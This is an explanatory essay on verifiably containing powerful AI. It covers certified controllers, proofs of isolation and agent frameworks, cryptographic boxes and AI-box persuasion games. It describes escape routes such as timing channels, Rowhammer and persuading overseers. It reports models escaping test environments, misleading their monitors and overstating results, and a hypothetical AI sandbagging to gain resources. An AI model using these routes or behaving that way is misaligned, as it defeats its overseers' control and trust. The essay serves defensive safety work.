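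The community's second check matters as much for a grid battery as for the Riemann hypothesis, because a valid proof is useless if it proves a slightly different theorem from the one people wanted. Experts had already agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and put it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, but nobody has vetted a standard formal statement of what a grid battery must do.

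### Certifying a neural controller

A proof about a neural network controller has to cover a function that nobody wrote by hand. Engineers usually find a second function that measures how close the system is to an unsafe state, then prove that the controller keeps that function's value within bounds.

Leave out the emergency calls, and let a tiny network set the charging power u from the charge s:

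u = 40 − 2·max(0, s − 30) + 2·max(0, s − 70)

Each "max" term is a ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero until its input turns positive. The network charges at the full 40 MW below 30 MWh and discharges at 40 MW above 70 MWh. Between those levels it adjusts the power gradually, passing through zero at 50 MWh. Suppose losses and metering errors can also shift the charge by up to 2 MWh either way in each quarter-hour. The next charge is then s′ = s + u/4 + w, where w is between −2 and 2.

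A barrier function is negative or zero in the safe states and positive in the forbidden ones. For limits of 10 and 90 MWh, B(s) = |s − 50| − 40 will do. The certificate has to show that if B(s) is at most zero, so is B(s′), whatever w turns out to be. The two neurons divide the safe range into three pieces, and on each piece the network is a straight line, so it is enough to check the ends:

| Charge now (MWh) | What the network does | Next charge, with the worst w (MWh) |
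|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | Adds 10 MWh | 18 to 42 |
| 30 to 70 | Halves the distance to 50 MWh | 38 to 62 |
| 70 to 90 | Removes 10 MWh | 58 to 82 |

Every result lies between 10 and 90, so a battery that starts within the limits never leaves them.

A Lyapunov function also proves that the system settles down. One that works here is V(s) = |s − 50|, the distance from half full. In the outer pieces, V falls by at least 8 at each step. In the middle piece, its next value is at most V/2 + 2, which is smaller than V whenever V is above 4. From 10 MWh, with the worst possible disturbances, V goes 40, 32, 24, 16, 10, 7, and keeps shrinking towards 4.

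When the disturbances are random, engineers can use a supermartingale, a function whose average value never rises from one step to the next. Suppose the function is never negative, starts at 1, and is at least 10,000 in every forbidden state. If the battery ever reaches a forbidden state with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least 10,000 × p to the average. The average cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 0.01%, the failure probability that the battery's specification allows.

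Larger networks are much harder to certify. A single layer of 100 ReLU neurons has at most 101 straight pieces with one input, but can have about 19 trillion with ten inputs, such as the charges of ten batteries. Finding an input that breaks a given condition is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

Verification programs therefore calculate rough bounds for a whole region instead of listing the pieces, and split the region only when the bounds are too loose. This method is called branch and bound. For a charge between 70 and 90 MWh, a rough calculation that treats the two neurons as independent puts the next charge between 48 and 92 MWh, and 92 is over the limit. The controller is actually safe in this region, and splitting the region at 80 MWh tightens the bounds enough to prove it. But splitting each of ten inputs into ten parts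 makes ten billion regions, and a certificate that lists them all is no longer small.

In her 2026 thesis, Ammann accepts that a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and proposes training a second neural network to act as the certificate. If a checker finds a state in which the certificate fails, that counterexample is used for further training, and the process repeats. The AI searches for the certificate, so only the small checker has to be trusted, but the checker still has to cover every state.

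Dalrymple's gatekeeper makes the problem easier, because only the small backup controller and the runtime check need a certificate. Its designers can keep the backup controller to a few dozen neurons if that is enough to hold the charge steady. The number of quantities in the world model is still a problem, because even a simple controller for a national grid has to deal with thousands of generators and lines.

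### Inventing a design

For the battery, finding a design mostly means training a familiar kind of network and adjusting it until the proof succeeds. AI systems can do this kind of engineering. Harder settings may need an idea that nobody has had, such as a new way to divide a grid into parts that engineers can certify separately. The evidence on whether AI systems can invent such ideas is less favourable.

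The research group Epoch AI tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

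In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the human researchers rejected both results. Two questions make a small sample, and researchers may be especially critical of work on their own subject.

Overstated results would matter less in Dalrymple's box, where only a checked proof counts. But Epoch AI's task also had a measurable goal, and the models fell far short of it, so an exact score is not enough to lead an AI to a new idea.

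Results in mathematics show that AI can invent when it can grade its own attempts, at least with enough resources. Metz writes that OpenAI's technology solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week. The effort used 10,000 AI systems and cost $15 million, according to Guardian figures in Business Today. The time and computing that a failed attempt takes may explain part of the difference. A checker can reject a bad lemma in seconds, but testing a training method means training a model. Controller design probably falls between these cases. Simulating a year of a battery's operation takes very little computing, but a detailed simulation of living cells in a bioreactor can be slow, which leaves the AI time for fewer failed attempts.

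### Stating the specification

To write a specification, an AI has to work out what people want, including what they never thought to mention, and express it in logic. Metz points out that someone must write formal specifications before an AI can verify software, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the software. Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the hard part once proofs are easy to produce.

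An experiment by Anthropic gives an idea of how much harder it is. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux and Rust* (2026) describes it, the researchers took 21 known logic bugs from four widely used software projects. A logic bug is a violation of a rule, or invariant, that a program should obey, and the rule is often nowhere in writing. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code and counted a bug as found if the model produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. In some trials they also told it the rule. In others it had to infer the rule from the code:

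| Method | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule | Bugs found when researchers supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

The model could reason about the code almost perfectly when it was given the rule, but missed about half of the bugs or more without it. For these programs, knowing what the code should do was therefore a greater obstacle than proving whether it did.

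Newer models infer rules better. On the version without supplied rules, code review by Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from remembering the bugs. When asked about them without seeing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. On nine bugs that no model recalled, the newer models still did better, but Mythos 5.2 found only five, compared with one for Opus 4.5 and none for Sonnet 4.5.

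Software is also a favourable case because code contains many clues to its purpose. The equation for a battery's charge, by contrast, doesn't show that the owner wants the cells to last ten years. An AI might have learned this from reading about batteries, and Dalrymple's reviewers would look for such omissions, but an AI-written specification can still have gaps.

Developers can avoid much of the work by reusing specifications. Anthropic and Theorem used each library's existing tests to define a failure, so they did not ask Claude to decide what the library was for. Theorem's *lf-lean* extends this with "task-level specification generators", procedures that people write once to produce a specification for every task of the same type, so human effort does not grow with the number of tasks. Theorem used this to translate verified material from Rocq into Lean, and reports a speed-up of 350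 times over manual verification. Somebody would have to design a similar generator for batteries, but it could then write a battery's specification from its capacity, power limit and contract with the grid operator.

Part of the job depends on value judgements rather than ability. Ammann points out that specifications contain choices about acceptable risk and about whose preferences count. An AI could calculate the cost of reducing the risk of a blackout from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, but not which risk the people who rely on the grid ought to accept. Her programme is therefore also looking for ways to let the people affected deliberate about that choice.

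### Modelling the setting

To build a world model, an AI has to choose which quantities matter, find equations for them and represent what it doesn't know. This is easier for a computer than for the weather, which has no manual. A processor's manual specifies what each instruction does, and engineers built the chip to match it, so much of the modelling in Anthropic and Theorem's project could follow the documents.

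AI can translate existing knowledge into formal language on a large scale. An internal Anthropic research model formalised Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Anthropic had expected the task to take several years. The model finished in 11 days with only occasional high-level guidance from people, though about 7% of the substantive lines came from several earlier attempts by Anthropic. The result has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib. The AI agents proved about 30,300 theorems along the way and used 29,500 of them.

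This is strong evidence that an AI could turn an engineering textbook into equations that a proof checker can read, but much weaker evidence that the equations would be right about a particular battery. When an AI misstates a step of Wiles's argument, some later proof will usually fail. But if its equations leave out the fact that ageing cells hold less charge, every proof can still pass the checker, and the theorem will describe the battery only as it was when new.

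Only measurements can reveal such a mistake, and they may take a long time. Suppose engineers want to confirm from operating records alone that the chance of a modelling error is at most one in a million per quarter-hour. To be 95% confident, they need about three million quarter-hours without an error, or roughly 85 years of data from one battery. They could watch 85 identical batteries for a year, but a hot summer or a market change would affect all of them together, so the records would not be independent.

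A more capable AI could make better use of the data, for example by noticing a physical mechanism that explains the readings or suggesting an experiment that tests the model where it is most likely to fail. But it cannot supply measurements that nobody has made, so the quality of a physical system's world model also depends on how long people have observed the system.

The language for writing such models is also unfinished. Ammann wants a common foundation for differential equations, random processes, software and neural networks, so that one model can contain all of them. The foundation would also have to handle ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. Until it exists, even a very capable AI has to combine models that different communities wrote in incompatible forms.

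### Why ARIA moved the £18 million

The machine-learning part of ARIA's programme would have worked on these same jobs. It was meant to help domain experts build mathematical models of complex systems and train verifiable autonomous systems. ARIA planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals, then award the £18 million to one non-profit.

Dalrymple told ARIA that he changed his mind because of the progress he saw across the last four or five frontier models. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, matched his impression. He had come to think that he would more likely than not select no team. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping at once. The chief executive agreed, and ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed.

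The money went to tools because Dalrymple and Ammann expected the tools to limit progress once AI could write the proofs. According to Ammann, today's proof software was designed for human users and cannot handle large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. She wants a system that lets many agents explore different proofs without waiting for one another, and that adds a new theorem to the shared store only if its proof passes the checker. Dalrymple also saw the tools as training material. AI companies want difficult tasks for their next models, and a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat because a proof, unlike a test, has to cover every case.

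Events in 2026 supported ARIA's forecast about proofs. They provide less evidence about its forecast for modelling, because that evidence comes mostly from mathematics and software. The decision also has a drawback for anyone who hopes to keep an AI's abilities separate. A dedicated team could have tried to train a system that was excellent at proofs about controllers and poor at everything else. If builders wait for general models to acquire this skill, the models they get will also be skilled at hacking and conversation.

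### What released models can already do

Released models are probably capable enough for the battery, if people who know batteries work with them. Engineers can write the world model and the specification, and training a small backup controller is ordinary engineering. Proving that the charge stays between 10 and 90 MWh is far easier than many of the proofs that AI wrote in 2026. It does not require a model as strong as the unreleased ones that produced some of the most impressive proofs, including the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

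The bioreactor is less certain. Released models could help write its equations and search for a controller, but engineers understand how living cells vary less well than they understand batteries. If the proof does not describe the real cells, writing better proofs will not help, so a company might need more experiments before it needs a more capable AI.

Released models don't appear to be enough for a national grid. The system has too many quantities for a straightforward certificate, so someone would have to find a good way to divide it up. Epoch AI's test concerned training methods, not grids, but it is a reason not to assume that a released model could find one. A stronger model might, and the Navier–Stokes result makes that more plausible, but nobody knows how strong it would have to be.

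Premise 3 is that the research needs an AI that can already defeat its limits. For tasks like the battery, this must now be a claim about models that people use every day, so the worry that people must first create a new and more dangerous AI does not apply. Developers already let these models browse the internet and talk to millions of people. Sealing one in a box to design a battery controller would give it fewer opportunities to do harm than it has now.

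It does apply to the national grid and to harder tasks, and progress in proof-writing is only limited reassurance there because the skills involved overlap with an attacker's. Claude found bugs in the libraries it was verifying, and Anthropic's logic-bug experiment also found previously undisclosed flaws in macOS and in part of the Linux kernel. Each improvement that brings a general model closer to certifying a grid may also make it better at finding a flaw in its own containment.

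## Whether the box would hold

Much of the box around a contained AI would itself be software. Testing it against known attacks would not settle much, because a very capable AI might find an attack that nobody had thought of. Dalrymple wants proofs instead, covering every program that could run inside. (No such proof stops the AI from persuading a person to let it out, which is a separate route.)

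### What a box has to guarantee

Security researchers often define confidentiality by comparing two runs, one with the AI in the box and one with a harmless program that counts to a billion. If everyone outside would observe the same thing both times, nothing inside the box affects the outside world. A useful box has to release an answer, so the definition allows the permitted output to differ between the runs, but nothing else that people outside can observe.

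Cloud-computing companies want the same property, but to protect what is inside the box, whereas the operators of a contained AI would want to protect everyone outside it. The companies run many customers' virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on one physical machine and have to keep them apart. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a tutorial at the programming-languages conference PLDI, describes a proof that each virtual machine stays secret from a defined observer, except for flows of information that the design permits. One theorem can serve both purposes, because if nothing outside the box depends on what happens inside, secrets cannot leak and the AI cannot affect anything outside.

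Whether the box would hold depends largely on how the proof defines the observer. An observer who can read memory but has no clock will not notice that one run took longer than another. A contained AI would look for signals that a real observer could detect but the defined one would miss.

Integrity concerns information going into the box. The operators give the AI a problem and some reference material, and it should learn nothing else. For example, if it could sense the load on a shared network, it might work out when the staff had gone home. This knowledge would not let the AI out, but the AI could use it to choose a time when an escape attempt was likely to succeed.

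### Layers of proof

Dalrymple's box needs a proof at each of three layers, and each proof relies on the layer below:

| Layer | What a proof would show | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Output interface | Only an answer that passes the check leaves | No other route out exists, and the check tests the right thing |
| Operating system | No program can send or receive information except through permitted channels | The processor follows its manual, and the model includes every channel |
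| Processor | The circuits carry out each instruction as the manual describes | The physics is right, and the factory built the chip as designed |

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Dalrymple said that the guarantee would then have only an exponentially small chance of failing if our understanding of how computers work is complete.

The seL4 microkernel shows how far verification of the middle layer has progressed. *seL4: from general purpose to a proof of information flow enforcement* reports a machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, the first complete such proof for a general-purpose kernel. The proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. An automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, which include the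 correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code. People can review that much code by hand, but other assumptions on the list are more worrying for a contained AI.

The AI could leak information through timing. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its model of the hardware, which the seL4 developers acknowledge is incomplete. If the box releases each answer as soon as the AI finishes, and the AI can choose to finish in any one of 1,024 different seconds, it can send 10 bits with every answer, whatever the answer contains. Operators can close this channel by releasing all answers at noon. Signals between programs that share a processor are harder to remove, but a contained AI could have its machines to itself, which makes this problem easier to avoid than in cloud computing.

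Another is direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. The seL4 proof requires such devices to be absent or to behave properly, so their drivers need verification too. Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which use direct memory access constantly, and a frontier model may need thousands of them on a fast network. A box for such a model would need proofs about far more than a small kernel. Dalrymple pointed out that companies have started to build confidential computing into GPUs, which could provide part of what such a box needs.

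The proof also assumes that memory works as specified. Rowhammer attacks violate this assumption using only operations the processor's manual allows. The theorem about the kernel remains valid, but it no longer describes the machine. This is a good reason for Dalrymple to want the processor's proof to start from physics, although that proof would account for Rowhammer only if its model included the electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells.

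Verified isolation is already a commercial product. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, made its Nitro Isolation Engine generally available on all virtual machines that use its Graviton5 processor. The engine is a small program within the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor can reach a customer's memory only through the engine. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS has proved confidentiality and integrity for the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, assuming that the hardware and the compiler are correct. AWS plans to extend the proofs to the engine's other security-critical parts and to let third parties inspect them. This is good evidence that engineers can verify the operating-system layer at an industrial scale, but much weaker evidence that the layer would stop a hostile superintelligence,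 because the proofs don't cover the hardware.

### Moon and Varshney's theorem

A proof about the output interface has to hold even though nobody can predict the AI's behaviour. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, therefore verify only the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and declare the AI as an empty procedure that returns some value of type "Action". Nothing else about the procedure is specified, so the checker accepts only a proof that covers every value of that type. Programmers call this "havoc" semantics.

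A simple interface for the battery problem shows how this works. The AI can either wait or submit a design with a proof. The interface keeps a count, s, of the designs it has released, and the policy allows it to release a design only if the checker has accepted the proof and s is zero. If the AI waits, the interface releases nothing, which satisfies the policy. If the AI submits a design, the interface runs the checker, checks whether s is zero, and releases the design only if both conditions hold, which also satisfies the policy. A superintelligence could choose between these two actions far more cleverly than a weak model, but it would have no others.

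Moon and Varshney write a policy as a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, a is the AI's action and e is the event the framework emits. Their theorem is that for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i.

Real frameworks are too complicated for a direct proof, so Moon and Varshney use two models. An abstract model describes safe behaviour in a few lines, and a concrete model describes what the framework does. They first prove that the abstract model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. Then they prove that the two models start in matching states, and that whenever the concrete model takes a step, the abstract model can take a step for the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state. They also prove that if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete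 one. The theorem follows by induction, because every concrete step in any sequence of actions matches an abstract step that has been proved safe.

### Effect exclusivity and the trusted base

The theorem concerns events in a model. To apply it to a real computer, Moon and Varshney must assume that everything the AI can do to the outside world goes through the verified interface. They call this assumption effect exclusivity. If the AI could open a network connection directly, or exploit a bug in the operating system, the theorem would not cover the result.

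For a contained AI, the most important assumption is that nothing can bypass the interface, because a technical escape normally means finding a route around it. The theorem guarantees only that the interface works, so the layers below have to block every other route. Moon and Varshney accept this and recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. They also note that engineers have audited today's sandboxes but have not formally verified them. Their example of the danger is Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that existed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

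The trusted base includes the policy, the definitions that link the two models to each other and to real effects, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. It also includes the code that turns the model's raw output into an action of the right type. Its task is simple, but it handles text directly from an untrusted AI, so a bug there would be the first one the AI could reach. The AI, its training and its prompts are outside the trusted base.

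### Specifications that demand nothing

A policy can also pass the checker because it requires nothing. This risk is higher when AI writes the specification, and Moon and Varshney used two Claude models to write theirs. As one precaution, the model that derived the safety property could see a description of the interface but not the code, so it could not define safe behavior as whatever the code already did.

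Each specification then had to pass three tests. It had to be valid Dafny. The checker had to reject the proof after the pipeline removed its substance, since a specification that an empty proof can satisfy imposes no requirement. The checker also had to reject the proof after a model deliberately introduced a plausible error into it.

These tests missed a real problem. One of the two agents that Moon and Varshney studied looked up documents and was supposed to read only those on an approved list. The template for the safety property had no field for documents, only one for calls to software tools. In a comparison run, the model could see the code, noticed the mismatch and left the tool-call field empty. The specification required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, which was true only because none were recorded. The specification passed all three tests and the checker accepted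 the proof, but nothing restricted which documents the agent read. Without access to the code, the model had used the tool-call field for documents, so the requirement still restricted what the agent read, though it referred to tool calls. Moon and Varshney propose another test to check that each part of the policy applies to something that can happen.

The battery's interface could fail in the same way, because a program that never records its releases satisfies "Every recorded release has an accepted proof" even if none of them has an accepted proof.

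### What Moon and Varshney verified

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only within one folder, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Across four runs with two agents, the checker accepted every proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. When they fed the Python program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

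To their knowledge, nobody had formally verified an agent framework in this way before. The demonstration is still small, and the larger frameworks that companies use may have dozens of actions. The proof doesn't cover timing, side channels, hardware or the Python system that runs the code. The guarantee also weakens as the interface gets broader. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the policy restricts almost nothing.

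That limitation is serious for commercial agents, which are useful because they can do many things. A contained AI only needs to submit an answer, so the method suits Dalrymple's box better than the products Moon and Varshney had in mind. However, the method does not restrict what a permitted answer contains, so a design could carry a hidden message even if the AI submitted it through the permitted channel.

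### Christiano's encrypted box

Christiano's 2010 proposal tries to make most of the physical computer irrelevant. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version that handles only addition, someone hides the numbers 12 and 5 by adding a secret key to each, say 30 and 50, which gives 42 and 55. Someone who doesn't know the keys can add these to get 97. The person with the keys then subtracts 80, the sum of the keys, to get 17, the sum of the original numbers. A fully homomorphic scheme can multiply as well as add, and any program can be built from those two operations.

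In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the procedure has four steps:

1. The operators create a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting, and keep the secret key well away from the computer that will run the AI.
2. They encrypt the AI's program and data with the public key. The computer runs the encrypted AI, which produces an encrypted answer.
3. They destroy the AI. The computer then runs the test on the answer, also under encryption, and the operators decrypt a single bit: pass or fail.
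4. If the answer fails, they decrypt nothing more. If it passes, Christiano would run the approved AI under encryption and decrypt only its output. For a battery controller, the operators could simply decrypt the design.

The argument for safety works by contradiction. Suppose the AI could make the computer do something that an outsider could detect, such as give off a particular pattern of heat. The outsider could then tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, and would have broken the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, the AI has no detectable effect while it runs.

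This would deal with several weaknesses of an ordinary box. The computer performs the same list of operations whatever the AI is thinking, so the AI cannot signal by finishing early. It cannot attempt Rowhammer, because it doesn't control which memory cells the computer uses. It also cannot read a clock or a temperature sensor, which closes the input side channels. However, the operators cannot monitor the AI's reasoning.

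The weak point is the secret key. Calculations with the key may leak traces of it as radiation, and Christiano worried that a sufficiently powerful AI could recover the key from detailed sensor data. He suggested doing those calculations on a quantum computer. He thought a formal proof of security would require the operators to shred the key and use another cryptographic technique to reveal the final message.

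### What encryption costs

According to Galois' *Revolution and Evolution*, homomorphic encryption could make a calculation up to a trillion times slower in 2011, and later between 1,000 and a million times slower. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, says calculations on current processors are thousands to tens of thousands of times slower. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that Intel's specialized chip performs encrypted operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor.

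Researchers can now run a small language model this way. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) reported processing 128 tokens (word fragments) in 366.4 seconds on one H100, a GPU common in data centres. The model, Llama 3 8B, has eight billion parameters. By November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) had reduced the time for a similar task to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

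An H100 should need roughly a hundredth of a second for the same task without encryption, so encryption still slows it by a factor of about 10,000. At that rate, the 11 days that Anthropic's model spent formalising Fermat's Last Theorem would become 300 years on the same number of chips. An hour of work on a battery controller would take about 14 months. Developers could use more chips, but the cost would rise in proportion, and frontier models are much larger than Llama 3 8B.

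Both systems also encrypt less than Christiano proposed. They are meant to hide a user's question from a cloud company, so they leave the model's parameters readable. Encrypting the parameters would make the calculations even slower. Christiano needed to encrypt everything because he imagined an AI that rewrites its own program. With a fixed model, encrypting the data might be enough, since the computer's behaviour would then look the same as if the model were processing meaningless text.

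### Splitting the AI among three computers

The July 2026 post *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* replaces homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, which two groups of cryptographers invented independently in the 1980s. The operators split the AI's program among three separate computers. Each computer holds numbers that look random, and nobody can learn anything about the program from the numbers on one computer alone.

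The splitting uses straight lines whose height at x = 0 is the hidden number. To hide 4, the system picks a random slope, say 3, and gives the three computers the heights of the line 4 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. To hide 5, it might use the line 5 − x, which gives them 4, 3 and 2. Any two computers could combine their points to find the line and the number it hides. Real systems use a finite set of numbers, so that a single point reveals nothing and every hidden number remains equally likely. If each computer adds its two numbers, they get 11, 13 and 15, which lie on the line 9 + 2x. The height of that line at x = 0 is 9, the sum of 4 and 5.

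Multiplication takes more work. The products are 28, 30 and 26, which lie on a curve that starts at 20, the right answer. But it takes three points to determine this curve, and further multiplications would increase that number. The computers therefore exchange masked messages to turn the curve back into a line.

Unlike Christiano's method, this one doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard for its secrecy, so unlimited computing power would not break it. It is also far faster. In a demonstration with the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, the split version ran only three times slower than the ordinary one.

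A frontier model would probably not run as well as the demonstration, which kept all three parts on the same computer, where messages took almost no time. The post recommends putting the computers at least a kilometre apart, each in a shielded and secure building, so every layer of multiplications would have to wait for a message to travel between them. Fan and colleagues identify the volume of communication as a main source of overhead when language models run this way.

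The proof also requires the computers to follow the protocol and never pool their data. With a contained AI, the danger is a physical effect that combines information from two of the computers, rather than the conspiracy one would worry about with people. If two computers shared a power supply, for instance, their total consumption could depend on the program even though neither computer's share does. Adding computers lets the scheme tolerate more leaks between them.

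### What happens as capability grows

A valid theorem stays valid however capable the AI becomes. Moon and Varshney emphasise this advantage over methods such as training the AI to behave well, which depend on its character. But a proof protects the real box only if its assumptions are true, and a more capable AI is more likely to find a false one.

If the proofs are correct and all their assumptions hold, no AI can escape by technical means, so the chance of such an escape is at most the chance that some assumption is false. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 3% for the hardware, 1% for the operating system and 1% for the interface. Then even an AI of unlimited capability has at most a 5% chance of escaping, and a weaker one has a smaller chance because it may not find the flaw. An ordinary sandbox almost certainly has some flaw, so the risk of escape approaches 100% as the AI's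 capability grows.

Repeated use would not raise this ceiling as long as the box stayed the same, because a box without flaws holds every time. How capable an AI must be to escape then depends on whether all the assumptions hold, which nobody knows. If they do, no level of capability is enough, but if one is false, the AI needs enough to find and use the flaw.

Most of the disagreement is about how high the ceiling is. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a December 2023 post, describes a box based on quantum encryption. Its author guessed that even if thousands of cryptographers agreed the box was sound, a superintelligence would have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw. No calculation supports this figure, but the author later found a flaw in the encryption scheme.

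The post also recalls a cipher machine that Bell Telephone built for the American military. It used the one-time pad, an encryption method with a proof of perfect secrecy. In 1943 a researcher noticed by chance that the machine gave off radio signals that revealed the messages. The proof was correct but didn't account for radio emissions, even though their physics was well understood. Dalrymple worries that a very advanced AI might discover new physics, but for the AIs of his critical period, a known effect that the model omits seems the more likely problem.

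Encrypted boxes depend on mathematical assumptions too. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on AI's growing ability to break codes. Green hopes that, in the best case, people will gain real confidence in the hard problems encryption relies on, provided AI doesn't undermine all of them. If the problem behind homomorphic encryption turned out to be easy to solve, Christiano's safety argument would fail, although the AI would still have to find a way to affect the computer from inside the encryption.

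Developers can look for false assumptions about the box before they switch the contained AI on. Released models already find flaws in widely used operating systems, so a team could have them attack the empty box for months and fix the flaws that turn up. But this search cannot show that the box is safe from an AI much better at finding flaws than those models.

People also have to keep the assumptions true. The seL4 proof guarantees isolation only if the operators configure the kernel in a particular way, and a technician who adds a network connection for maintenance can quickly undo that isolation. The temptation to loosen the restrictions will probably grow as the AI becomes more useful. A company that receives one excellent design a day may want ten, and widening the AI's interface may be the easiest way to get them. So the guarantee could weaken as capability grows, even if the AI never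 tries to escape.

### Containment today

OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped from a test environment, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous…*. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control unreleased models in tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

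Besides escapes, the Axios report describes models that gave their monitors misleading explanations. These events show that some models can already escape at least one set of ordinary limits, but they can't show whether a fully verified box would hold, because nobody has put a frontier model in one. A developer who wanted a model that capable to design a controller for a national grid would need a better box than OpenAI's test environment, and would have to finish verifying it before the models improved much further.

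## Whether the AI could persuade its overseers

Even if a box has no technical flaws, the people around it can open it. To persuade them, the contained AI has to shape something they read or hear, and Dalrymple's plan is meant to leave it very little to shape. He said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the AIs of his critical period might be very persuasive about very damaging ideas.

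### What people would still see

| What the AI might shape | What the plan does about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Nobody talks to the contained AI | Nothing, as long as staff keep to the rule |
| Proofs | A program checks them, and no person reads them | Nothing |
| Explanations | Weaker AI systems explain the specification, which people approve before the contained AI starts work | Engineers may also want someone to explain the design |
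| Designs | Only a design with a valid proof leaves the box | Engineers may study the design |
| Error reports | Nothing leaves when a proof fails | Staff still learn that the AI failed |
| Requests for more access | The AI has no way to send them | Repeated failures may have the same effect |

A battery controller's design is mostly a list of network weights, which would be hard to use to make an argument. A design in readable code is riskier, because the AI could put an argument in the comments or variable names. Developers could automatically remove the comments and replace the variable names before anyone read the code.

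Failures are harder to deal with. An engineer whose grid problem has failed ten times will want to know why, and an explanation from the AI would be very useful. Staff may also be curious about rejected answers. A commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* pointed out that operators who hold the key could decrypt a bad answer just to see it, and wanted a form of encryption that would let them decrypt only the answers that pass.

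Another commenter compared the AI to an inventor locked in a dungeon by a dictator and ordered to build a doomsday device. The inventor pretends the job is very hard, shows the dictator impressive prototypes that don't work and keeps asking for more resources. Others replied that Christiano's AI couldn't do any of this, because its overseers would see nothing until it produced an acceptable answer. But one of them thought refusing to answer might still be the AI's best move, because people might try again with a similar AI and give it more resources. Dalrymple's plan has the same weakness, since staff can respond to a failure by loosening the limits even if the AI never asks them to.

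### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known evidence that an AI could talk its way out comes from games in which a human played the AI. In 2002, Yudkowsky twice played a boxed AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. He promised Nathan Russell $10 and David McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box, but both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an Oxford paper about confined AIs that only answer questions, cites his three wins in five as a sign that even a human can argue his way out.

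The games are good evidence that people can be persuaded even if they cannot imagine an argument that would change their minds, but they are a poor guide to how often persuasion would work. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five opponents had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were volunteers, and the one who lost a high-stakes game later wrote that Yudkowsky's methods had been of more interest than the money. The players also agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether the arguments would work on a real overseer.

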